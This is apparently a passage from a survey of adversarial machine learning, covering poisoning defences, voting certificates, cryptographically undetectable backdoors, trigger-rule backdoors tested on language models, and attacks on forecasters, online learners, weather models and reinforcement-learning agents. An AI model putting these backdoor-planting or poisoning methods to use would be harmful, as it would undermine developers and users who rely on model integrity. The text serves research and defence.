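Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed for spam filters, discards training examples that lower accuracy on a held-out sample. It does not work against backdoors or feature collisions, because both leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

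*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) removes outliers by comparing each training example with its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poisoned image of a frog that has the features of an airplane will mostly have airplanes as neighbours, so its "frog" label doesn't fit and the filter removes it.

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to add enough similar poisoned examples that they become one another's neighbours. If the filter checks the ten nearest examples, eleven poisoned frogs with almost identical features can keep one another from being removed, because each has the other ten as its nearest neighbours. The defender can check more neighbours, but is then more likely to remove rare genuine examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Koh and colleagues as evidence that strong attacks can defeat this kind of filtering.

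Other defenders inspect the trained model. For each class, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to that class. If most classes need a patch of 100 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 9, the small patch is probably a trigger. The search uses gradients much as an evasion attack does.

Attackers can respond by using broader triggers than a fixed patch or word. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes backdoors that respond to a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern across many words. Blocking one triggering input doesn't help, because the attacker can write endless others, so the defender has to recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In Kaneko's experiments, an existing reconstruction method provided enough information to recover moderately complex rules,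 but it needed more examples as the rules became more complex.

Geiping and colleagues found that only strong differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the trained model, gave even partial protection against gradient matching.

### Voting certificates

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a provable defence against poisoning. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example's content. The developer trains a separate submodel on each group, and the submodels vote on every input. Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

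If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction stays the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each class has a number, and in a tie the class with the smaller number wins. The term t is therefore 0 if the winning class has the smaller number and 1 if the runner-up does.

Suppose 250 submodels give 150 votes to the top class and 60 to the second, with the other 40 spread over the remaining classes. Each vote the attacker moves from the first to the second reduces the lead of 90 by 2, so after 45 changes both classes have 105 votes. If the top class has the smaller class number, it wins the tie, and the certificate covers 45 insertions or deletions. Otherwise it loses the tie, and the certificate covers only 44. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so in both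 cases the certificate covers 22 altered examples.

Such a large lead is rare on difficult data because each submodel trains on so little of it. With 250 submodels on CIFAR-10, each gets about 200 images and is right only 35% of the time, so the correct class gets about 88 votes on average.

| Dataset | Submodels | Clean accuracy | Insertions or deletions certified for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
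| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each submodel can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 submodels on CIFAR-10, this version has a clean accuracy of 89.02% and certifies half the test pictures against 392 changed labels. An earlier method based on randomised smoothing certified half the pictures against 175 changed labels.

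*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several submodels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a correct prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the submodels learn from as few examples as possible.

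These certificates are far too weak for data scraped from the web. To guarantee a prediction against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need a lead of about 500 votes. Even if the vote were unanimous, that would require at least 500 submodels, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can later sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the loan amount.

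One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company makes the classifier check whether a few digits of each application are a valid signature on the rest. If they are, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it works normally. If the signature scheme is secure, a bank that can only submit applications can't find one that the backdoored and honest classifiers would answer differently. Even someone who has seen backdoored applications can't make new ones without the key. But a bank that can read the classifier's code might notice the check.

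The other constructions remain hidden even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data. They apply to models whose first-layer weights are random and never change during training. In one type, called random Fourier features, each feature is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but chooses the "random" weights so that a small change to the input in one secret direction shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every feature, so a score of 3 for approval becomes roughly −3.

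To detect this, the bank would have to distinguish the company's weights from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way to do this would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and base encryption schemes on them. A similar backdoor for networks with one hidden ReLU layer relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of fully interconnected nodes hidden in a large random graph. Neither kind of problem has been proved hard, and the white-box results do not cover ordinary deep networks, which train all their layers.

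The result also limits certificates against adversarial examples. Suppose an honest training method of this type produced a perfectly robust classifier. A dishonest trainer could produce one that looks the same but can be fooled on every input. A fast verifier that never certifies a vulnerable classifier would have to reject the second one. If it accepted the first, it would tell the two apart and reveal the backdoor, which the proof rules out, so it must almost always fail to certify the honest classifier too.

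Customers can try to protect themselves without detecting the backdoor. They can supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company followed the agreed method, but this is difficult if they also rely on the company to design the method. Training the model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if customers know roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

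An attacker who can only poison data has much less freedom. Kaneko proved that if a trainer can install a trigger rule using labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too complex for the defender to learn therefore cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could install a simple secret rule and the defender could recover it, but neither succeeded with a cryptographically hard rule.

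Kaneko's theorem does not cover poison optimised for a particular attack, such as gradient matching. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggers, but a defender with only the model and ordinary data may never come across one.

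## Attacks on forecasters and online learners, from 2016

An attacker can gain by planning ahead when the victim is a forecaster or an online learner.

### Editing a forecaster's recent history

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, attacked a linear autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones, then treats that prediction as an observation to predict the value after it. In their example, each day's forecast is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value from two days before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts are 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday.

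The attacker misreports the past values to move the forecasts towards a target. Raising Monday's value by 1 raises Friday's forecast by 0.21, while raising Tuesday's value by 1 lowers it by 0.475. An attacker who wants a higher forecast for Friday and can change each value by 0.1 would therefore report 1.1 for Monday and 1.9 for Tuesday, which gives a forecast of −0.67. Some targets are impossible. If the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday are 1 and 10, for example, the forecast for Friday has to be 4.4.

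For longer series, the attacker minimises the weighted squared distance between the forecasts and the target, subject to limits on each change or on the total change. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The forecaster's weights are fixed, so this is an evasion attack, despite the paper's title. The attacker may be able to calculate the weights rather than steal them. In the example, the three forecasts and Tuesday's value give two equations for the two unknown weights.

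Alfeld and colleagues fitted a model with five weights to US natural gas prices from 2014. Their attackers could only raise past values, by up to 0.1 in total. One attacker wanted two spikes of 0.15 in a ten-day forecast and came very close to the best forecast the model could produce for that target. The other wanted two dips and produced only the second one.

They also tested how the damage depends on the attacker's budget, which a forecaster might reduce through inspections or legal penalties. As the budget shrank, the attacks weakened and the optimal attack lost its advantage over simpler ones. They left designing a robust forecasting model to later work.

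The attacker in this study sees all the past values before changing any of them. An attacker who has to choose each change before the next value arrives cannot do better than this one, and Alfeld and colleagues also left that case open.

### Attacks as optimal control

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed a common framework for these problems. In control theory, a system has a state xₜ, which changes according to known dynamics when the controller applies an input uₜ:

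xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The controller chooses the inputs to minimise a running cost g at each step plus a terminal cost that depends on the final state:

g_T(x_T) + Σ gₜ(xₜ, uₜ), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

In Zhu's framework, the attacker is the controller. The running cost usually measures the effort or visibility of the attack, and the terminal cost measures how far the attacker is from causing the intended harm.

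| | Test-time attack | Batch poisoning | Sequential poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The picture or other input | The learner's model | The learner's current parameters |
| Control input | The change to each pixel | The whole training set | The training example at step t |
| Dynamics | Adding the change to the picture | The training algorithm | One update, such as a gradient step |
| Running cost | The size of the change | The distance from the clean training set | The distance from the clean example, or 1 per example |
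| Terminal cost | Infinite if the label stays the same, otherwise zero | The distance from the model the attacker wants | The same as for batch poisoning |
| Number of steps | One | One | Many |

The framework also covers some defences, as well as attacks that give bandit learners false rewards. In adversarial training, for example, it treats the defender as a controller who steers the model with extra training examples.

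Control theory offers little for the first two columns because it has not focused on one-step problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhu, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop talk, quotes Steve Wright's remark that "One-step control is not control". For sequential attacks, control theory offers efficient methods when the attacker knows the dynamics, and reinforcement learning can help when the attacker can only probe them. Control theory also suggests limiting how far an attacker's inputs can move the learner, as a general defence.

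Zhu lists several limitations. The framework assumes that the costs of separate actions add up, which would be wrong if, for instance, an alarm reacted only to the largest change. An attack stated as a control problem can still be hard to solve, because a learner's dynamics are usually complicated and nonlinear, and the attacker may not know them fully. Most of this work also leaves out game theory, so the victim does not adapt its strategy to the attacker's.

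### Planning a series of pushes

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a quantity from 0 to 1 in two steps, and 80% of the first push persists into the second step. The pushes u₀ and u₁ must satisfy 0.8u₀ + u₁ = 1, and the attacker wants the sum of their squares to be as small as possible.

The solution works backwards. After any first push, the second must be 1 − 0.8u₀, so the total cost is

u₀² + (1 − 0.8u₀)²

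This is lowest when u₀ = 0.8/1.64, or about 0.49, which makes the second push about 0.61. The total is then 0.61, compared with 1 for a single push at the end. Splitting the push gives a lower total, even though a fifth of the first part fades, because squaring penalises large pushes heavily.

Random noise can change the state between the two steps. If it adds 0.1 after the first push, the second push needs to be only 0.53. The best attack is therefore a rule that chooses each push based on the current state, rather than a fixed list of pushes.

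Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, applied this method to forecasters. Their attacker changes the quantity itself, such as electricity demand, instead of falsifying the readings of a sensor. If the environment is linear, it evolves as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B(uₜ + wₜ)

where the vector xₜ contains the recent values and a constant 1, and wₜ is noise. The forecast is also a linear function of xₜ. The attacker minimises the expected sum of (forecast − target)² and λuₜ² over all the steps, where λ sets the price of effort.

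This is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem with a moving target. The attacker works backwards from the last step, as in the two-step example. At each step the lowest remaining cost is a quadratic function of the state, so the best push is a weighted sum of the recent values plus a constant. The attacker can calculate all the weights before the attack starts.

In one experiment, the environment oscillated around zero and the attacker wanted forecasts with half the natural amplitude. Over 50 trials, the attacker's average cost was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 with the LQR attack. A greedy attack, which minimised only the cost of the next step, averaged 1,492, much worse than no attack.

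This failure occurred because the forecaster gave the newest value a weight of 0.41 and the value two steps earlier a weight of −0.68. A push that corrected one forecast therefore had a larger, opposite effect two steps later, so the greedy attacker had to push harder each time.

Chen and Zhu used model predictive control for a nonlinear environment. The attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again. To make each plan, he guesses a series of pushes and simulates where they lead, ignoring the noise. He then approximates the dynamics near that path as linear, solves the resulting LQR problem to improve the pushes, and repeats until they stop changing much.

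They tested this on a simulation of US economic growth, based on a model fitted to quarterly data from 1947 to 1991. Planning helped much less here. The attacker's average cost was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ without an attack, 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy attack and 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with planning. The attacks were also large. In the run they show, one planned push changed quarterly growth by 5.9 percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation of the largest noise in the model.

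An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the forecaster can estimate both. In a third experiment, the attacker watched for 17 steps, fitted linear models to what he saw, and updated them as he attacked. His average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. Chen and Zhu attribute the extra cost to a chaotic period early in the attack, after which the forecasts settled near the target. Their forecasters had no defence and did not respond to the attack.

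### Poisoning online learners

Someone attacking an online learner can watch the effect of one poisoned example before choosing the next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who knows the learner's update rule but not the future data or the distribution it comes from. At each step, the attacker sees the new example, alters it and passes it to the learner. The attacker tries to minimize the size of the changes plus a penalty for the distance between the learner's parameters and the ones the attacker wants.

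They also used model predictive control. The attacker samples a series of future examples from those he has already seen, plans changes to all of them, makes only the first change and then repeats. They compared this with a greedy attacker and with a "clairvoyant" attacker who knows the whole series in advance.

In the first experiment, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1. The learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Costs were summed over 500 steps and discounted by 1% per step.

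| Attack | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Model predictive control, planning 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The greedy attack achieved 11% of the possible saving, while planning achieved more than 99%. The learner moved a centre about 1% of the way towards each new example. Under the objective used in this experiment, a greedy attacker would at first move an example by only about 0.1, which shifts the centre by 0.001. That shift persists, and its later benefits add up to more than fifty times the immediate one, so a planning attacker makes much larger changes early on.

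These changes might be easy to notice. To hold the upper centre near +3, the attacker has to keep moving the examples that would otherwise pull it back towards +1. The average move is about 2, which is two standard deviations of the group. The experiment had no detector, so it did not test whether the changes would be noticed.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked online logistic regression, a supervised classifier. For an example with features x and label y, it updates its weights by

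θ ← θ + ηyx / (1 + exp(yθᵀx))

where η is the step size. The attacker could alter the features but not the labels. Across five datasets for this learner and five for the clustering one, greedy attacks did only slightly better than no attack. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven datasets where it planned 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time allowed it to plan only 20 steps ahead, and reinforcement learning did better. The planning attackers often had higher costs than the greedy one for about the first 50 steps and recovered them later.

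They also proved a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. With n earlier observations drawn from N possible examples, the extra discounted cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(2γC / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2ᴺ⁺¹/δ) / 2n )

where C is the highest possible cost in one step and γ is the discount factor. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 1.4 million observations for the limit to fall below the highest total cost possible, C/(1 − γ). The experiments, which used 1,000 earlier observations for the real datasets, are much better evidence that the attacker can manage without this knowledge.

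The voting certificates for poisoned training sets assume that the attacker fixes the poisoned data before training begins, so they do not cover an attacker who observes the learner and reacts. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute certified bounds on the damage from such an attacker and use the bounds to design more robust learning algorithms. Their motivation is fine-tuning large models on feedback from users who may be untrustworthy.

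Such a bound is easy to find for a simple learner. Suppose it keeps a running average that starts at 0, rejects readings below −1 or above 1, and computes each new average as 99% of the old one plus 1% of the new reading. If honest readings average 0 and the attacker controls a random 10% of all readings, he can't raise the expected average above 0.1, however he times his changes.

### Neural forecasters

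A probabilistic forecaster predicts a distribution of possible future values, so an attacker can target the forecast's uncertainty as well as its average. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives the attacker's problem as

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ η: ‖E[χ(Y₁, …, Y_τ)] − t‖²

where δ is the change to the past values, η is the budget, Y₁ to Y_τ are the random future values, χ is the quantity the attacker cares about and t is its target value. For example, suppose an option pays the amount by which a share price exceeds 100, and the forecaster thinks prices of 90 and 110 are equally likely. The expected payment is 5. If an attack changes the two prices to 88 and 112, the average price is still 100, but the expected payment rises to 6.

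The forecaster usually estimates such averages from random samples, which makes their gradients harder to calculate. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, developed a way to differentiate through this sampling. A standard technique is to write each sampled value as a mean plus a standard deviation times a random number. If the random numbers stay fixed, the samples change smoothly with the input, and the attacker can average their gradients. Dang-Nhu and colleagues report that attacks using small changes to the input succeeded in stock trading and in forecasting electricity consumption.

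Time-series foundation models train on data from many fields and then forecast new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity, weather and sales. Each model received 128 past values. The attacker could change the latest 25% to 100% of these, each by at most 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series.

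The attacks were PGD, with full knowledge of the model, and SimBA, a black-box random search. The table gives the increase in forecast error as a multiple of the error without an attack. Each range runs from the least to the most affected dataset, with each dataset's increase averaged over the budgets.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6–48.8 | 0.96–3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31–1.63 | 0.06–0.72 |
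| UniTS | 0.06–1.46 | −0.01–0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04–0.81 | 0.37–1.60 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not reported | 0.52–2.50 |
| Chronos | Not reported | 0.05–1.11 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable, with errors of up to about 50 times their normal level. TimeMoE looked robust against PGD, but SimBA did more damage to it on all eight datasets. When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, it is a sign of obfuscated gradients, so the PGD results probably overstate TimeMoE's robustness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's gating mechanism, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients. UniTS was more consistently robust, perhaps because it had trained on several kinds of task, though the researchers did not test this explanation separately.

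These budgets are not small, although the paper describes its perturbations as minimal. For a series with a standard deviation of 1, they allow changes of a quarter to a full standard deviation at each altered step. Because variance grows with the square of the scale, the same setting allows relatively larger changes if the series is measured in smaller units.

The most recent values were usually the most vulnerable. Longer histories improved accuracy without an attack but gave the attacker more values to change. When the attacker could alter half the values, extending the history from 128 to 512 values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable to PGD, although the TimesFM model with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million. The study did not test any defences.

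### AI weather models

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacked Google's GenCast, then the leading AI weather forecaster. GenCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere as input, each with more than 5 million values on a global grid. To predict the next state, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps.

Weather agencies estimate the values on the grid by combining measurements with an earlier short-range forecast. The difference between that forecast and the final estimate is called the background error. Imgrund and colleagues let the attacker increase the noise in each variable by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. They argue that an attacker who controls one of about 100 weather satellites could increase it by more than this.

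The attack approximates gradients with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, because calculating them through all 40 steps would take too much computation. It draws new noise levels for each of its 50 updates. This allowed it to outperform two earlier attacks on diffusion models, which used a single noise level.

They tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather two days ahead at 100 places chosen at random from the 1,000 largest population centres. They counted weather as extreme if it deviated from the seasonal norm by more than a 99th-percentile threshold.

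| Forecast | Average increase with the full budget | Noise needed for an extreme forecast | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 metres per second | About 0.08% | 3.07% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | About 0.08% | 2.96% |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | 221 mm | Less than 0.05% | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast for the target region and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. When it hid the 2006 European heat wave, however, it produced a forecast of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which a forecaster would probably question.

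The last column of the table comes from a statistical test for extra noise, which assumed the defender knew the exact amount of normal noise. The attacks in this test used only enough noise to produce an extreme forecast. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. This goes further than the evidence, because the test measured only the total amount of noise, which the attack was designed to keep small. A detector that looked for unusual patterns in the noise might work better.

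In the experiments, the attacker also controlled the grid directly. A real attacker would have to alter measurements before the agency combined them with other data, and keep doing so as new forecasts replaced old ones. He would also need GenCast's parameters or a good substitute. With one forecast every 12 hours, an attack that needed 1,000 queries would take 500 days.

The attack in *FABLE* (2025) is designed to change a weather model's forecast at chosen places with almost no effect elsewhere, while keeping the altered input close to the original. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for steering weather forecasts towards a chosen target through small, hard-to-detect changes to the initial conditions.

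Imgrund and colleagues discuss three further defences that they did not test. An agency could check every extreme forecast against a traditional physics-based model, but this would miss an attack that hides a storm, because the altered forecast would not be extreme. Adversarial training might help, but they expect it to be too expensive or to reduce accuracy. Using only trusted data sources would lower the risk but also reduce accuracy somewhat, and an attacker could still compromise one of those sources. They recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless agencies can fully trust their data.

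## Attacks on trained policies, from 2017

By 2017, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning could play many Atari video games from the screen image alone. Such a network resembles an image classifier whose labels are joystick moves, so it might share a classifier's weaknesses. But each agent collects its own experience during training, so two agents that play the same game may rely on different features, and an attack made on one might not transfer to the other.

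### Gradient attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that play Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. The method needs a correct label, which game frames don't have, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and changed every pixel in the direction that made the network less confident in that action.

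In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an l-infinity budget of 0.001) cut the agent's score by half or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, so saving the frame in the usual 8-bit format would erase it. An attacker with this budget would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network.

Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot did even more damage. Huang and colleagues limited these attacks to the same total change as the l-infinity attack. The network's input is the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so a limit of 0.001 per number allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, one such attack added a fake ball below the real one.

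The attacks also transferred between agents, so perturbations made on one agent lowered the score of another that had learned the same game from a different random start. They worked less well when the second agent was trained with a different algorithm, but still lowered its score significantly in most games. The attacker still needed access to the game to train their own agent.

### Choosing when to attack

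Huang and colleagues attacked every frame. In Pong this wastes effort, because a wrong move rarely matters while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the agent had a strong preference, which they measured as

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent moves up with probability 0.90, stays with probability 0.07 and moves down with probability 0.03, then c is 0.87. If all three actions are about equally likely, c is near 0. When c exceeded a threshold, the attacker used the Carlini-Wagner method to make the agent prefer the action it had liked least.

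Across five games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step. The rule is only a rough guide to the best moments to attack, because it measures how sure the agent is, not how much reward a mistake would lose. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) used a Pong agent's value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, to time their attacks. This was also more efficient than attacking every frame.

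Lin and colleagues also tried to lead an agent to a chosen state. Their attacker trained a model to predict future frames, used it to search for a series of actions that would end near the target, and altered the current frame so that the agent took the first of these actions. The attacker then planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that the agent could reach by random actions, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could lead an agent to a rare and dangerous one.

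### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a common definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s), the set of observations that the threat model allows in state s.
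3. The agent sees only ŝ and chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment pays the reward r(s, a) and moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Both depend on the true state.

For a car with a falsified position reading, s is where the car is and ŝ is where it believes it is. If the policy is fixed, its value under the worst attack satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s): Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

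This is the standard equation for an optimal policy, with a minimum over false observations in place of the maximum over actions. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which his actions are the false observations, his reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the agent is part of his environment. He can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to search for the attack.

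The agent's side of the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three states and two actions. In state 1 only the second action earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3 only the first action does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always picks the right action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an attacker who can replace any state with any other shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The agent then picks the wrong action every time, and its value is 0.

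An agent that chooses its action by coin toss at every step has a value of 50, and the attacker can't change that because the agent ignores its observations. No deterministic policy, which always responds to the same observation in the same way, does at least as well from every state. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomized one.

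Random policies don't fully solve the problem either, because no memoryless policy is best from every starting state. If the agent ignores its observations and picks the first action 90% of the time, its value is about 61 from state 1 and 66 from the others. If it always picks the first action, its value is 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1, where it remains stuck.

Memory can help because a series of false observations may be implausible even when each one is plausible by itself. A car that was in the left lane a tenth of a second ago can't now be two streets away. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that an agent facing a fixed attacker of this kind has a partially observable problem, in which the best action generally depends on earlier observations and actions. They demonstrated this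 in a small grid world with a goal and several traps. The attacker, who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell, made an ordinary optimal policy hit a trap repeatedly. A controller with eight memory states reached the goal almost as well as if there had been no attack.

This grid world involved no neural network, so the failure came from the policy itself. An agent can therefore be vulnerable either because its network misreads a slightly altered input or because its policy does not allow for errors in its observations.

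### Learned adversaries

The same researchers then trained neural networks as attackers. Each attacking network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each number that the victim observes, clipped to the budget. Training uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and requires no gradients from the victim, but it does require running the victim many times.

The learned attacker was tested on four simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. Against ordinary agents, the strongest earlier attack reduced the four-legged Ant's reward from 5,687 to 268, so the robot barely moved. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. Like the planning attacks on online learners, the learned attacker can do less damage at first in order to do more later.

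The learned attacker also showed that earlier tests had overstated the robustness of agents defended by the smoothness penalty described below. An Ant trained with this penalty kept a reward of at least 3,412 under five earlier attacks but only 2,511 under the learned one. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the corresponding rewards were 3,668 and 2,908. These agents were still far more robust than ordinary ones.

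No single attack is strongest on every task. PA-AD, a later method, uses a learned network to decide how the victim's action should change, and a gradient method to find an observation that causes the change. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that PA-AD reduced an ordinary Ant's reward to −3,107, while the learned adversary of 2021 reduced it to −1,398. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the older attack was much stronger, reducing the reward to 79, compared with 823 for PA-AD. Evaluators therefore have to run several attacks, as they do with classifiers.

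### Smoothness penalties and training against an attacker

The obvious defence, attacking the agent during training, worked badly at first. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked a simulated humanoid at half of its training steps. Even when it was not under attack, the trained agent received a reward of 234, compared with 5,271 after ordinary training. A classifier still receives the correct label when its input has been altered, but a robot that keeps falling over never receives the reward for walking and so cannot learn from it.

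They proposed a smoothness penalty instead, which makes the agent act similarly on similar observations. It is based on a bound on the damage from the worst attack:

largest loss of value ≤ α × largest change in action probabilities, where α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward

The change in action probabilities is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, and the bound uses the largest change that any allowed false observation can cause. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only if the distance is less than about 0.01. The bound gives a reason to penalize changes in action probabilities, but the evidence that the penalty works comes from experiments.

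For robots, the penalty is the largest squared difference between the intended action in the true state and in any allowed false state. This is close to TRADES, which penalises changes in a classifier's probabilities. A humanoid trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, while an ordinary one dropped from 5,271 to 884. In Pong, an ordinary agent won 21–0 without an attack but lost 21–0 under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, while an agent trained with the penalty won 21–0 in both cases.

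The penalty addresses the misreading of inputs but not a bad plan. In 2021 the researchers therefore also alternated between training a learned attacker and training the agent against it. Some agents had a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from earlier steps. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average reward without an attack and the second is the lowest average under six types of attack:

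| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Learned attacker and memory | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167; 636 | 3,705; 1,076 | 3,487; 1,224 | 3,291; 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472; 1,086 | 4,487; 2,908 | 3,920; 3,219 | 3,842; 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687; −872 | 4,292; 2,511 | 5,612; 716 | 5,359; 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117; −660 | 3,632; 3,028 | 5,766; 2,485 | 6,157; 4,806 |

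The combination was the most robust on all four robots, although its lead on Walker2d was negligible. Memory alone gave little or no protection. Training against the learned attacker without memory or the penalty did worse than the penalty on every robot, and the Ant's reward under attack was only 33. The penalty may matter so much for the Ant because it observes 111 numbers, compared with Hopper's 11, which gives an attacker many more ways to mislead its network.

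### The conflict between ordinary reward and robustness

Robust training often makes an agent worse when nobody attacks it. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could approximate:

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Robust training: no attack | Robust training: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
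| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

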